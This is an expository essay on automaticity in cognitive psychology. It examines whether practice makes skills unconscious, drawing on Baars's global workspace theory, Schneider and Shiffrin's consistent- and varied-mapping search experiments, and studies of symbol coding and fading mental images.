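# Controlled and automatic processing, and whether practiced skills become unconscious

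## What practice is supposed to do to consciousness

Automaticity is the ability to carry out a skill with little attention, usually after long practice. A learner driver, for example, attends to the clutch, then the mirror, then the gap in the traffic. She stops talking at junctions, and afterwards she could tell her instructor most of what she did and in what order. Ten years later she plans a meeting while driving to work, and if a colleague asks how many times she changed gear, she has no idea. Practice has made her driving faster, less demanding of attention and harder to describe. Its effect on her experience of changing gear is much less clear.

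In *A cognitive theory of consciousness*, the cognitive psychologist Bernard Baars (1988) claimed that people are conscious of what is new in a task and become less conscious of what is routine. People who drive the same route every day, he wrote, become less conscious of the predictable actions it requires, then more conscious of them again when something new happens on the road. But if a driver cannot report a gear change, practice may have removed her experience of it, her attention to it, her ability to remember or describe it, or even the step itself.

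### Controlled and automatic processes

A controlled process needs attention and has limited capacity, so it is usually slow and serial, but a person can use one immediately on an unfamiliar task. An automatic process needs little attention or effort, usually develops through long practice, and is hard to stop. Walter Schneider and Richard Shiffrin studied the distinction experimentally in 1977 by having people search displays for letters. Neither definition refers to consciousness, so the claim that automatic processes are also unconscious needs separate evidence.

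The two ideas are easy to confuse because both appear in a well-known list of the features of automaticity, which the social psychologist John Bargh gave in 1994: lack of awareness, lack of intention, efficiency and lack of control. Reading can show all four. A fluent reader who glances at a billboard reads the word without deciding to and with almost no attention. She cannot look at the word without reading it, and she does not know how she got from the shapes to the word.

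Moors (2015), in *Automaticity*, defines such features separately. On her account, a person controls a process when she has a goal about it and that goal brings about the state she wants. If the goal is to start the process, "controlled" means the same as "intentional". If the goal is to prevent, change or interrupt the process, control depends on whether she can do so, and the billboard reader cannot. A process is efficient when it takes little or no attentional capacity. A process is conscious when the person is conscious of its input, its output and the transition between them, and otherwise it counts as unconscious.

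Moors's definition sets a low bar for calling a process unconscious. The billboard reader sees the letters and knows the word, but the process counts as unconscious because she is not aware of how she gets from one to the other. Much of the experience can remain. *In the Theatre of Consciousness* (Baars, 1997) points out that most people who look at the printed word "inchoate" hear it in inner speech, even when they try not to. The process is automatic, but it results in a conscious experience. Anyone who claims that a skill has become unconscious therefore has to specify which part of it is unconscious.

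The features of automaticity do not always occur together. The commuter's driving is efficient, and she may be unaware of its details, but she meant to drive to work and can pull over when she likes. Moors notes that some theorists focus on efficiency and others on lack of control, while Bargh considered all the features. The experiments Moors reviews are evidence against perfect coherence among goals, attention and consciousness. Finding that a practiced skill no longer competes for attention therefore shows that it is efficient, but leaves open whether the person is aware of it.

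### Why new tasks should need consciousness

Baars uses contrastive analysis, which compares closely matched conscious and unconscious processes to find what consciousness adds. For example, he compares a 30-decibel sound when it is new with the same sound once the listener has grown used to it and no longer notices it. He argues that the nervous system still represents the unnoticed sound, so the two cases should differ in little besides consciousness. An ordinary hearing experiment might instead compare a 20-decibel sound with a 30-decibel one, both of which the listener hears. In *Cognitive views of consciousness*, Baars and McGovern (1996) compare the method to Newton's work on gravity, saying that he could use the concept only because he could imagine zero gravity. Practice seems to provide many such pairs, since the same person does the same task before and after it.

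Baars's theory, which builds on these contrasts, describes the brain as a large collection of specialized processors. Each does one narrow job quickly and well, and they work unconsciously and in parallel. The global workspace is a limited-capacity store whose contents are conscious and available to all the processors. Baars and McGovern compare it to the podium at a scientific meeting. Experts can talk in small groups, but an expert who wants to reach the whole room has to compete for the podium. A group that already has a way of solving a problem can deal with it at its own table. A new problem has to be presented from the podium, because no group has an established way of solving it and nobody knows in advance who can supply what is missing. Once the right experts have found each other, they can leave and work on their own. In the theory, the processors needed for a skill likewise come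 to work together without the global workspace as a person learns it.

Because a conscious message is broadcast to the whole system, only one can go out at a time. Most people find it hard to multiply 23 by 79 in their heads, and it gets harder the more steps are conscious. Baars and McGovern point out that this calculation is trivial compared with the grammatical analysis the same people perform on every sentence without noticing. With practice, the predictable steps of mental arithmetic can also become automatic, which speeds up the work.

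Specialists are quick but inflexible, which is the opposite weakness. Baars describes a driver who resolves to stop at the grocery store on the way home but follows his usual routine without error and ends up at home, because he was not conscious of the errand at the critical intersection.

Baars's global workspace explains why routine work does not need to be conscious, but it does not follow that routine work is unconscious. A specialized process could keep broadcasting results that no other process requires. Baars addresses this by adding the condition that conscious events must be informative, meaning that they leave the nervous system some uncertainty to reduce. When the brain can predict a step completely, no uncertainty remains, and on his view the step fades from consciousness. His expectation about practice therefore rests more on this condition than on the workspace, and a psychologist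 could accept the workspace and still doubt that practiced steps fade from consciousness.

### What a clean contrast holds constant

Contrastive analysis works like an experiment, in which one thing varies and the rest stays fixed. When researchers use practice to produce the variation, at least three things have to stay fixed.

The stimulus is the easiest factor to control. A learner driving on an unfamiliar street in the rain and a commuter driving on her own road differ in more than experience, because anyone would meet fewer surprises on a familiar road.

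Adults normally attend to the meaning of what they hear or read. Baars and McGovern ask their readers to try to recall the wording of the previous sentence, expecting that most will remember only the gist. A child who spells out a page and an adult who follows its plot are reading it for different purposes, and that alone could explain a difference in what they can report.

The process is the hardest of the three. A child asked to add seven and five may count up from seven, while her mother simply remembers twelve. The mother reports no counting because she did none. A psychologist who compares the two is therefore comparing counting with remembering, and learns nothing about how conscious and unconscious counting differ.

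Baars acknowledged that his contrasts might not be minimal. Citing the psychologist John Anderson, he raised the possibility that automatic skills are unconscious because they exist in a procedural format that people cannot read consciously. He wrote that ideally, experiments would test every such alternative, but in the meantime he relied on the breadth of the existing evidence. He also asked whether very faint stimuli go unnoticed only because the neural activity they cause is too brief. The same worry applies to practice, because if a step that once took a second now takes a twentieth of a second, the person has far less time to notice it, whatever else has changed.

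### Experience, access and attention

The word "conscious" has at least two meanings, which the philosopher Ned Block distinguished in 1995. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, or what it is like to be in a state. Access consciousness is the availability of information for report, reasoning and the control of action. Cowan, Ahmed and colleagues, in *Theories of Consciousness From the Perspective of an Embedded Processes View*, trace how Block's account of access changed. He first tied it to reportability. In 2005, in terms close to Baars's, he described phenomenal content as what differs between experiences of red and green, and access content as what the global workspace broadcasts. By 2011 he identified the contents of access consciousness with those of working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep available for a short time. Some researchers hold that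 the two kinds of consciousness in fact always occur together, and others hold that experimenters can study only access consciousness.

Reportability, the ability to put a mental content into words when asked, is narrower than access. A driver may be unable to say how hard she pressed the brake but still be able to press it that hard again on request.

Baars means his theory to cover experience itself, but his evidence comes from people's reports. He counts people as conscious of an event if they can say so immediately afterwards and an experimenter can verify that they are right. He knew that this standard would miss some real experiences, but he preferred that error to crediting people with experiences they never had. The standard is sensible for collecting clear cases of consciousness. It is less helpful for showing that an experience is absent, as claims about practice require, because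 people can fail a strict test for an experience they did have.

Attention is also distinct from consciousness. Cowan and colleagues use the word to mean carrying out one kind of processing at the expense of another. In Baars's theater metaphor, attention is the spotlight, and whatever it falls on is conscious. But a person can attend to a place without becoming conscious of a word shown there. When experimenters flash a word where someone is attending and mask it quickly enough, she cannot reliably detect it, yet it still affects how she processes words related in meaning.

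Whether people experience things they aren't attending to is more disputed. For example, a reader may or may not have faintly felt the pressure of her chair before someone mentioned it. Cowan and colleagues hold that information has to enter the focus of attention before a person has conscious access to it, but they leave open whether some rudimentary phenomenal consciousness could exist outside that focus.

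### Four reasons an expert may be unable to report a step

Suppose the commuter cannot say how she picked the moment to change gear. There are four explanations to consider:

1. The step runs, and she does not experience it.
2. She experiences the step but does not attend to it.
3. She experiences the step, but then forgets it or cannot put it into words.
4. The step no longer runs.

Taken strictly, Baars's claim is that a practiced step continues without being conscious. To support it, an experimenter would first have to show that the step still happens, for example from its share of the response time or from errors that only this step could produce. The performer would then have to fail to report the step under the best available conditions, meaning that she knew beforehand what to watch for, was not distracted, was asked immediately, and could point if she had trouble answering in words.

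Baars and McGovern point out that an apparently unconscious event may have been conscious so briefly or vaguely that nobody could recall it a fraction of a second later. They call this the "zero point" problem, and note that William James understood it and suggested that there are no unconscious psychological processes at all. As a partial solution, they borrow a test from the psychologists Larry Jacoby and Colleen Kelley, who ask whether people can deliberately keep a piece of information from affecting what they do. If people try and fail, the process behind it is plausibly unconscious. Baars and McGovern concede that this may establish only "practical" unconsciousness, the inability to report an event or act on it. In Block's terms, that is a lack of access. The conclusion that there was no experience is a further inference that can be disputed.

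If an experienced driver can't report a step in changing gear only because she isn't attending to it, she should be able to report it as soon as she does. But this test requires the step to stay the same when she attends to it. Baars observes that when something interferes with an automatic skill and makes it more conscious, the skill also becomes slower and more serial. A driver who starts to watch her gear changes may therefore have gone back to making them as a learner does, and her report would then describe a controlled process that her attention produced. If she could report the step while her speed and errors stayed the same, that would be much stronger evidence that the experience had been there all along.

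An experiment that George Sperling published in 1960, which Baars uses to show how fleeting a conscious event can be, is the model for how experts might forget steps they were conscious of. Sperling flashed a grid of letters for a fraction of a second. People insisted that they had seen all the letters but could name only three or four. When a marker pointed to any one position just after the letters vanished, they could name the letter that had been there. All the letters had been available to them briefly, but they lost the rest while reporting the first few. An expert would fit this pattern if she could answer a question about a step when interrupted mid-task but not at the end. If she instead had difficulty putting the step into words, she would be unable to describe it but could pick it out from alternatives or reproduce it.

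Forgetting an experience and never having had it can be very hard to tell apart. Cowan and colleagues discuss attribute amnesia, in which people use a piece of information on every trial and then cannot recall it. For example, they judge whether a patch of color matches the word before it, then do poorly on a surprise question about what the color was. Their poor recall could mean that they learned to make the judgment automatically, without the color ever entering the focus of attention, or that the color entered it too briefly for them to memorize.

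If practice has eliminated a step altogether, the change should be visible in performance. A beginner who takes every step needs more time for problems with more steps. An expert whose times no longer depend on the number of steps has probably stopped taking them, although steps that run in parallel could also flatten the times. Errors specific to the eliminated step should disappear as well. If remembered answers have replaced the step, the expert's advantage should vanish on unfamiliar problems, because knowing that seven plus five is twelve does not help with a sum one has never seen. When the step is gone, an expert who reports no such step is correct, and her report is not evidence that anything runs unconsciously.

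More than one of these explanations may apply to the same skill. The commuter might no longer decide anything about her route, might feel the wheel in her hands without attending to it, and might forget each glance at the mirror within a second or two.

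## Searching for letters under consistent and varied rules

A commuter practices dozens of things at once, so it is hard to tell which of them practice has changed. Schneider and Shiffrin used a much smaller task, in which people searched for letters and digits on a screen for thousands of trials. The experimenters varied the rule that decided which characters were targets. Under one rule the search became quick and almost effortless, but under the other it stayed slow however much people practiced. Schneider and Shiffrin (1977) established this difference between the rules. Their second paper that year, *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing* (Shiffrin and Schneider, 1977), tested what people had learned.

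### Two rules for the same search

Every trial started with a memory set, a list of one to four characters to look for. The participant looked at a dot for half a second and then saw 20 frames in immediate succession. Each frame was a square with four positions. One to four of these held characters, and random-dot patterns filled the rest. Half the trials contained a target, a character from the memory set. All the other characters were distractors. The experimenters measured how often participants detected the target when each frame stayed on the screen for a given time.

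Under consistent mapping, a stimulus always calls for the same response. A participant might look among consonants for 7, 4, 8 and 1 on one trial and for 2, 5, 8 and 3 on the next. The list changes, but digits are never distractors, so she should report any digit she sees. Under varied mapping, the same stimulus is a target on some trials and a distractor on others. For example, the targets and distractors might all be consonants, and she might have to report a K on one trial and ignore it on the next.

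Adding characters to the memory set or to the frames made varied search much harder but had almost no effect on consistent search. Every consistent condition was easier than the easiest varied one. With four characters to remember and two in each frame, people under consistent mapping detected about 92% of targets when each frame lasted 120 milliseconds. For varied mapping with the same numbers of characters, Shiffrin and Schneider put the detection rate at about 60%, even though each frame lasted 200 milliseconds.

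They concluded that people used two processes. In controlled search, a person compares the displayed characters with the remembered ones, one pair at a time. In automatic detection, the target attracts her attention without a search.

### How a serial search adds up

Schneider and Shiffrin also ran a single-frame version and measured how quickly people responded. In their model of controlled search, a person compares one remembered character with everything on the screen, then does the same with the next remembered character, and stops as soon as she finds a match.

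Suppose each comparison takes 40 milliseconds and switching takes no time. With four remembered and four displayed characters, there are 4 × 4 = 16 possible comparisons. If no target is present, the participant has to make all of them, which takes 16 × 40 = 640 milliseconds. If a target is present, the match is equally likely to come at any comparison from the first to the sixteenth, so she makes (16 + 1) / 2 = 8.5 comparisons on average, which takes 340 milliseconds. Seeing the characters and pressing the button add about the same amount of time however many characters there are.

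Each additional character on the screen requires four more comparisons, which add 160 milliseconds when no target is present and an average of 80 milliseconds when one is. Response times in this kind of search should therefore rise twice as steeply with the number of characters when there is no target. *Automatic/Control Processing and Attention* (Schneider, Dumais and Shiffrin, 1982) reports this pattern in the varied condition, where response times rose in a straight line. In the consistent condition, the size of the memory set had little effect and the number of displayed characters had none.

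In Schneider and Fisk's *Degree of consistent training* (1982), when people held four characters in memory and a target was present, each additional displayed character added about 75 milliseconds to the search under varied mapping and about 3 milliseconds under consistent mapping. The varied-mapping figure implies that one comparison takes a little under 40 milliseconds, close to the value in the example.

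The slopes are stronger evidence that extra characters stopped slowing the search than that people had been comparing characters one at a time. A search that examines all the characters at once can also slow down as more are added, if each one adds noise to the decision. The two-to-one ratio is not a reliable sign of serial search either. Psychologists had taken it as proof of serial search when people look for a combination of color and shape, such as a green T. But when Pashler (1987), in *Detecting conjunctions of color and form*, gave people that task with two, four or eight items, the slopes with and without a target were essentially the same.

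Practice alone barely reduced the time that each extra item added to a search. Schneider and colleagues cite an experiment by Kristofferson in which people searched their memory under varied mapping for 30 days. Each extra item added 36.8 milliseconds in the first five days and 36.0 in the last five. Under consistent mapping, the added time fell from 28 to 19 milliseconds over the same period. Fisk and Schneider found a much larger drop when they asked people whether either of two words belonged to any of the categories they were holding in mind. Consistent practice cut the time added by each extra category from 92 milliseconds to 2.

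People under varied mapping did get faster overall, presumably because parts of the task, such as using the buttons, stayed the same from trial to trial. But their search did not become automatic after a month of repetition. This matters for Baars's claim about practice because it shows that the number of times someone has done a task is a poor guide to whether it has become routine. For a task to become routine, what the person has to do must also be predictable from what she sees.

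### Turning old targets into distractors

Because people learn to tell digits from letters as children, the early experiments could not separate the effect of a consistent rule from the effect of searching for a familiar category. To separate the two, Shiffrin and Schneider trained four new participants with consonants only. Two of them always looked for letters from the first half of the alphabet (B to L) among letters from the second half (Q to Z), and the other two did the opposite. Participants always had four letters to remember, and each frame contained two letters.

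Over the first 1,500 trials, with 200-millisecond frames, the detection rate rose from just over 50% to about 90%. False alarms fell from about 12% to 3%, and correct responses became about 100 milliseconds faster. The experimenters then shortened the frames to 120 milliseconds for another 600 trials. By the end of those trials, people were detecting about 82% of targets. Shiffrin and Schneider estimated that someone using controlled search would have needed frames of 600 to 800 milliseconds to do as well.

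After these 2,100 trials they swapped the two sets of letters, so that the old targets became distractors. They told the participants about the swap, went back to 200-millisecond frames, and continued for 2,400 more trials. Detection fell well below the level at which the participants had first started. The participants had originally taken about 900 trials to reach 90% detection, and now took about 2,100.

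After the swap, people did worse than beginners, which suggests that something they had learned was now getting in the way. If practice had made them better at searching in general, they should have kept much of their skill, and if the skill had only stopped being useful, they should have returned to their starting level.

This effect occurred even with the familiar distinction between digits and letters. Shiffrin and Schneider also made the swap with participants from the earlier experiments, who had done roughly 20,000 trials. Those who had looked for consonants among digits now looked for digits among consonants, and the others did the reverse. When a trial contained two targets, the estimated chance of detecting both fell from about 80% to about 20%. It barely recovered over 12 blocks of 132 trials. Even after 18 further blocks with longer frames, there was no appreciable sign that participants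 detected the new targets automatically.

### Why a trained letter is hard to ignore

Shiffrin and Schneider proposed that consistent practice produces an automatic attention response, so that a trained target draws a person's attention whether or not they want it to. This helps as long as the letter remains a target. When the targets and distractors switched roles, the former targets still drew attention and slowed the search for the new ones.

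They tested this. Each frame now contained four characters in a square, and participants searched one diagonal under varied mapping while ignoring the other. On some trials, a target from their earlier consistent training appeared on the diagonal they were supposed to ignore. For example, a digit might appear there while someone was searching for consonants, even though a digit could never be a correct answer.

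Participants detected 84% of targets when no such character appeared, 62% when one appeared in the same frame as the target, and 77% when one appeared one frame after the target. When one appeared one frame before the target, they detected 82%, which was not significantly different from 84%. The trained character therefore held their attention for less than 200 milliseconds.

False alarms stayed at 4% whether or not the trained character appeared, so participants were not mistaking it for a target. In another experiment, people could ignore the irrelevant diagonal when its characters had no history of consistent training and were not on the current list, doing as well as when only two characters were on the screen. The difficulty was therefore specific to characters that participants had learned to look for, much as the billboard reader could not help reading the word.

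This explanation also accounts for why practice fails under varied mapping. Attending to K helps when K is a target but hurts when it is a distractor. Shiffrin and Schneider thought that an attention response probably starts to form under varied mapping, but that people inhibit it because it keeps directing them to the wrong character. They had only indirect evidence for this. If they were right, a character that is usually but not always a target might acquire a weaker response.

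Schneider and Fisk tested such intermediate cases with nine students. In each block of trials, four of the letters were each a target 10 times. One of them was never a distractor, and the others were distractors on 5, 10 and 20 trials. Some comparison letters were targets 9 times and distractors 61 times. After 6,720 trials, the students had improved more at detecting a letter the more consistent it had been. Relative to the comparison letters, detection of the letter that was a target and a distractor equally often had improved at about half the rate of the fully consistent one. The letter that was a distractor twice as often as a target did no better than the comparison letters.

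The overall trend is clearer than the differences between neighboring conditions. For instance, performance on the fully consistent letter did not differ significantly from performance on the letter that was a distractor on 5 trials. In the test blocks, performance improved significantly over time only for the fully consistent letter. Performance on that letter was still improving when the training ended.

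Even a completely consistent rule doesn't always eliminate the delay from searching for more targets. Mullennix, Sawusch and Garrison (1992), in *Automaticity and the detection of speech*, had eight people listen for consonants in spoken syllables. Four listened for one consonant at a time and four listened for three. Under consistent mapping, the group listening for three was slower by 181 milliseconds in the first session and 68 in the last. Under varied mapping, the gap grew from 124 to 175 milliseconds. The listeners under consistent mapping were probably still getting faster, so longer training might have closed more of the gap. But for at least two weeks of practice, their search was neither fully controlled nor fully automatic.

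### Other explanations for the flat lines

Digits and letters differ in shape as well as in category. Chow (1986), in *Automatic detection, consistent mapping, and training*, suspected that people could pick out the targets by their shape, without special training. He tested two groups of 12 students for five half-hour sessions each, far less practice than Schneider and Shiffrin's participants had. In one experiment, the students looked for digits among angular letters such as K and X, or for angular letters among digits. In the other, they looked for angular letters among rounded ones such as C and Q, or the reverse, so the targets and the other letters did not belong to separate categories.

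Under varied mapping, the fitted lines for Chow's first experiment show accuracy, corrected for guessing, falling from about 50% with one character on the screen to about 36% with four. Under consistent mapping, accuracy fell only from about 52% to 49%, a slope not significantly different from zero. The second experiment gave nearly the same result. Chow's students had also switched the roles of targets and distractors between sessions, which on Shiffrin and Schneider's account should have kept their search from becoming automatic at all.

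Chow is right that a flat line does not by itself show that practice has made a search automatic. He also complained that Schneider and Shiffrin never specified how much training automaticity requires, so they could explain almost any result by saying that people had practiced enough or too little. But it is hard to see how shape could explain the reversal experiments, because the letters B to L look just as different from Q to Z after the swap as before it. Chow's students could exchange targets and distractors and still produce flat lines, whereas Shiffrin and Schneider's participants did worse than beginners after the exchange. There are probably two ways to search quickly. One uses an obvious difference in shape and is available almost at once, and the other depends on what people have learned to attend to.

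In 1985 the psychologist Patricia Cheng raised a different objection, arguing that participants had restructured the task by regrouping the items into categories, and that nothing had become automatic. Someone who needs to find 7, 4, 8 or 1 among consonants can ignore the list and look for any digit. In the example above, that would reduce 16 comparisons to four, so the search would take 160 milliseconds without a target and an average of 100 milliseconds with one. The search would be faster but still controlled, and the length of the list would no longer affect its speed.

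In one experiment, Shiffrin and Schneider gave participants 24 sessions of about an hour under varied mapping with two fixed groups of four consonants. On each trial, either group could supply the targets, and the other supplied the distractors. Participants eventually did as well with four letters to remember as with two, which suggests that they had learned to search for the group as a whole. With another set of consonants, which the experimenters mixed freely from trial to trial, four letters remained harder than two.

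The experimenters then made the mapping consistent for both sets. Within four sessions, participants were detecting both targets on over 90% of two-target trials with the letters that had been mixed and over 95% with the letters in fixed groups. The difference between two and four remembered letters also disappeared for both sets.

Chow says that Schneider and Shiffrin appealed to this last result when they answered Cheng in 1985, and he objects that they did not explain why it was a sign of automaticity. The objection is fair, because searching for a category would also make list length irrelevant, as it had with the fixed groups before the switch. The speed of the improvement is better evidence for Schneider and Shiffrin. Participants had already learned the fixed groups but still improved sharply once the mapping became consistent. With the mixed letters, they needed only four sessions,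 although learning the fixed groups had taken 20 or more. Cheng could still reply that a category is easier to learn when it is always the target.

How search time changes with the number of characters on the screen is a clearer test of regrouping. Someone who searches for a category still has to check each displayed character, which at 40 milliseconds per comparison should add about 20 milliseconds per character when a target is present. Under consistent mapping, each character added about 3 milliseconds. Regrouping can explain that result only if people can also check the categories of several characters at once. Shiffrin and Schneider acknowledged that they could not easily reject a related possibility, that a target attracts attention automatically and the person then checks its category in a single step. But in that case the automatic attention response would still be what finds the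 target.

### What the participants noticed

Awareness was not the main measure in these experiments, but Shiffrin and Schneider recorded some of what their participants told them. The four people trained on consonants all said they rehearsed the memory set with considerable effort for about the first 600 trials, then stopped rehearsing and only glanced at it. When the targets and distractors changed places, they tried various methods and ended up rehearsing again, then rehearsed less after another week of practice.

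The participants seem to have stopped rehearsing, which is a simpler explanation than rehearsal becoming unconscious. Once any letter from B to L was a target and attracted attention by itself, they no longer needed to keep the current four in mind. Their performance fits this explanation, since they were detecting more targets than before and would later detect them at speeds that controlled search could not match. Nothing in the results suggests that rehearsal continued without their knowledge.

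The comparisons are a different case, because people may never have been aware of them. Shiffrin and Schneider divided controlled processes into two kinds. Accessible ones, such as rehearsal, are slow and easy to notice, and people can change them when an experimenter asks. Veiled ones, such as comparing characters in a serial search, happen too quickly for people to observe. A beginner who took 40 milliseconds per comparison would make 25 comparisons a second. She would know that she was searching and that it was hard work, but she could not list the comparisons.

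Oswald and Gadenne note that cognitive psychologists commonly equate controlled processes with conscious ones. Shiffrin and Schneider did not. Their main example of a controlled process, the comparisons a person makes when searching for letters, is largely hidden from that person. Practice cannot have made these comparisons unconscious if they already were. According to the theory, practice under consistent rules makes them unnecessary. Gordon Logan later proposed something similar for calculation, where remembered answers replace the steps.

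Practice reduced participants' effort in searching for the letters, but it also seems to have made the letters more noticeable and harder to ignore. Participants reported that the trained letters tended to "jump out" at them during normal reading, even though they had practiced only with capitals. One found this so distracting that they would not try to read for an hour or more after a session.

Baars could accept this. A participant usually cannot predict whether or when a target will appear, so its appearance is informative in his sense, while repeating a list she no longer needs is not. But a letter can also catch her attention in a newspaper, where it is of no use to her. So whether something is informative at the moment does not fully predict what a practiced person will be conscious of.

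People also had little idea of what they had learned. Before the digits and consonants changed places, all the experienced participants predicted that the switch would make no difference. They were startled by how hard the task became, and some were dismayed. They could recognize every character and had done about 20,000 trials, but they did not know that their skill depended on which characters had been targets.

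Shiffrin and Schneider proposed that an automatic process activates information in short-term memory, where it may last for as little as a few milliseconds. If a person does not attend to the information, it can disappear at once, and she may be unaware that the process took place. They suggested that conscious experience may consist of the part of short-term memory that people attend to. However, their participants described how they did the task in general and did not report individual steps as they happened, so the "zero point" problem remains.

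## Baars's evidence that practiced steps fade from awareness

Shiffrin and Schneider recorded only a few remarks about what their participants noticed. Baars needed experiments in which people practiced a task and reported what they were conscious of to argue that practice removes awareness. His 1988 book describes two in some detail. In one, people turned letters into symbols, and in the other, they compared shapes with one they had memorized.

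### Turning sentences into shapes and numbers

In 1979 the psychologists Langer and Imber taught people a code that replaced each letter with a shape and a number. The shape was a triangle for A to I and a circle for J to R, and the number was the letter's position within that group, so B became a triangle and 2. To code an L, a beginner has to work out that it falls between J and R, remember that this group takes a circle, count J, K, L to get 3, and write down both symbols.

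A preliminary group said they were still conscious of the details after coding two sentences, but not after six. In the main experiment, one group coded two sentences and another coded six. The two-sentence group reported being conscious of the details and could list more of the steps than the six-sentence group.

Langer and Imber then called some participants "Bosses" and others "Assistants", and gave the rest no title, although everyone did the same work. When they coded again, the Assistants who had coded six sentences made four times as many errors as before and took 40% longer. Bosses did about as well as people without a title. Among those who had coded only two sentences, the Assistants did as well as the Bosses.

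On Baars's interpretation, a person who is conscious of the steps can see that she is competent, so the title has little effect on her. Someone who is no longer conscious of them cannot check this, and she accepts the suggestion that she is doing badly.

Baars does not give the number of participants or errors. Four times as many errors could mean 40 instead of 10 or 4 instead of 1, and in a small group a rise from 1 to 4 could easily be due to chance. Baars retells the study with the same figures in his Substack essay *When Skill Becomes Automatic* and does not mention any attempt to repeat it.

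He also says that the coding had become automatic after six sentences, but the only sign he mentions is that people no longer felt conscious of the steps. This makes the experiment poor evidence that automatic processes are unconscious, because he identifies the automatic process by the loss of awareness. An independent test might have had people code while doing something else.

Six sentences is very little practice. If each sentence has 50 letters, six have 300, about a third of the trials that people needed to become good at searching for consonants. But the code is consistent, so participants could have memorized some of the answers. About one letter in eight in English is an E, so a participant would code E about 12 times in two sentences and 37 times in six. By then she might remember that E is a triangle and 5, and she would list fewer steps because she was taking fewer. She might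 not have seen a Q at all and would still have to count to code one. If memorized answers explain the reports, people should stop noticing the steps for E long before they stop noticing them for Q.

### Why a title might harm practiced coders

The practiced Assistants became both slower and less accurate, so they had not simply traded one for the other. This is surprising if their coding was automatic. Distraction by a discouraging title does not easily explain the result, because distraction should do more harm to a task that still needs attention, and the less practiced Assistants were unaffected. Tiredness alone does not explain it either, because the Bosses who had coded six sentences kept up their performance. At most, tiredness might have made people quicker to give up when the experimenters called them Assistants.

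A better explanation may be that the title made practiced coders doubt themselves, so they went back to working out each letter. If they had partly forgotten the steps by then, the work would be slow and full of mistakes. People who had coded only two sentences still remembered the steps and could use them easily. If this is right, remembering the steps protects people from the title's effect, whether or not they experience each step as they take it. A written reminder of the steps should protect them just as well.

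Baars's explanation also depends on what people can recall. The participants described their awareness after they finished coding. Someone who experienced every count from J to L but forgot it immediately would give the same report as someone who experienced nothing, and would have just as little evidence of her own competence. So the experiment may show that people who cannot describe how they do a task are easier to discourage, but it does not show what they experienced while doing it.

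### A mental image that fades and returns

A 1982 experiment by the psychologist John Pani comes closer to the evidence Baars needs, because Pani asked people about a particular mental image and varied how much they needed it. He used arbitrary shapes that participants could not have learned before, arranged in a graded series so that neighboring shapes looked alike and distant ones were easy to tell apart. Each participant memorized one shape, then saw two others and chose the one that was more like it. The choice was harder when the two shapes were more alike.

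With practice, people reported being less conscious of the memorized shape, even over as few as 18 trials. They also became faster and more accurate. Baars puts the correlation between practice and awareness at −0.90, which means the decline was very regular, though it could have been small. When the choices became harder, the image of the shape tended to return.

Baars concludes that people kept using a representation of the shape after they stopped being conscious of it. They must have retained some information about the shape, or they would have chosen at random, but that information may not have been an image. Suppose the shapes range from short to tall and the memorized one is the tallest. After a few trials, a participant could stop picturing it and just choose the taller figure. If two figures were almost the same height, she might picture the memorized shape again to make sure. The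 image would fade and return, as Pani found, without her using an unconscious image in between.

A second task that also requires visual imagery could help separate these explanations. It should interfere with practiced participants' choices if they still rely on an image they cannot report, but much less if they have switched to a rule about height. Alternatively, the image may remain, but participants ignore it on easy trials because they are looking at the figures in front of them.

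Baars and McGovern later described typing, reading and keeping one's balance as largely unconscious in their details, but neither the coding experiment nor Pani's clearly shows a practiced step continuing unconsciously. The coding experiment provides no evidence that the unreported steps still took place. Pani's participants could apparently bring the image back when they needed it, so they still had access to the information, whether or not their experience of the image had faded.

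Baars suspected that inner speech fades in the same way. For example, some clinicians think depressed people may rehearse self-critical thoughts until they can no longer control them. He knew of no study that directly supported this idea, and suggested that an experiment like Pani's could test it.

### Fading without practice

Baars treats these results as part of a much larger group of cases in which repetition reduces awareness. A burst of white noise seems quieter after several hundred milliseconds. A word repeated over and over starts to seem meaningless, although psychologists have disputed the evidence for this. In 1960 Pritchard, Heron and Hebb mounted a tiny projector on a contact lens so that its picture moved with the eye, and the picture faded within a few seconds.

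Baars argues that the nervous system still represents a sound that people no longer notice. He takes this argument from the psychologist Evgeny Sokolov, who pointed out that people react again if the sound changes in any respect. To detect a change, the nervous system must have some record of what the sound was like before.

But a record of a familiar sound differs from a practiced step that is still taking place. Baars notes that even a single neuron adapts to repetition. One that has stopped responding to 300 electrical pulses a second still responds to rates below 280 or above 320. When someone gets used to a sound, some of the cells that first responded to it may likewise have stopped responding, so her brain may be doing less with the sound than it did at first. A driver's foot, by contrast, has to keep pressing the pedal whether she notices it or not. Losing awareness of a sound is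 therefore weak evidence about whether a driver experiences the pressure of the pedal.

Baars also considers experiences that do not fade, such as chronic pain. He argues that pain remains informative because it is important to a person's goals. This answer weakens the theory's predictions, because a sufferer may learn nothing new from today's pain. If importance can make an event informative, it is hard to say in advance which practiced steps should fade. Pressing the brake, for example, is routine but matters a great deal to the driver.

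### When a routine breaks down

If people stop noticing steps because the steps are predictable, they should notice them again when something unexpected happens. Baars gives the example of a cyclist who becomes conscious of steering and balancing again when a pedal falls off. Similarly, if a car's power steering fails, the driver suddenly notices how she is turning the wheel.

These examples are anecdotes, and the task changes along with the person's awareness. The steering wheel is now heavier, so the driver has a new sensation and a new problem to solve. She notices that the wheel is easier to turn while the car is moving, which Baars observes she did not need to consider before. At least some of what she becomes conscious of is therefore new, rather than an old step that practice had hidden. Pani's experiment is better evidence for a return to awareness, because the memorized shape stayed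 the same when the choices became harder.

Like a breakdown, teaching may keep the details of a skill available. Baars suggests that teachers may be able to describe knowledge that other experts have lost access to, because teachers often have to explain it. A driving instructor may have changed gear more often than most commuters and still be able to describe every movement. If so, what people can report depends on how often they have to put a skill into words, as well as on how much they have practiced it.

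### From awareness to control and monitoring

Baars uses the evidence from practice to argue that consciousness helps people monitor what they do. His argument has four steps:

1. As people practice a task, its details become predictable, and they lose awareness of them.
2. They also lose voluntary control over those details.
3. They become less able to monitor the details and correct them.
4. These losses go together because the global workspace makes a conscious plan available to many specialized processes that can check it. Details that are no longer conscious miss these checks.

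In this theory, consciousness broadcasts a plan to other processes, which check it for errors. A speaker who notices a grammatical mistake in her inner speech knows at once that something is wrong, usually without thinking of the rule. Baars gives the example of a slip attributed to the clergyman William Spooner, who supposedly said "our queer old Dean" instead of "our dear old Queen". The phrase is grammatical and contains only real words, correctly pronounced, so only a process sensitive to its meaning or to what Spooner intended to say could catch the mistake. Broadcasting a plan widely makes it more likely to reach a process that can detect the error.

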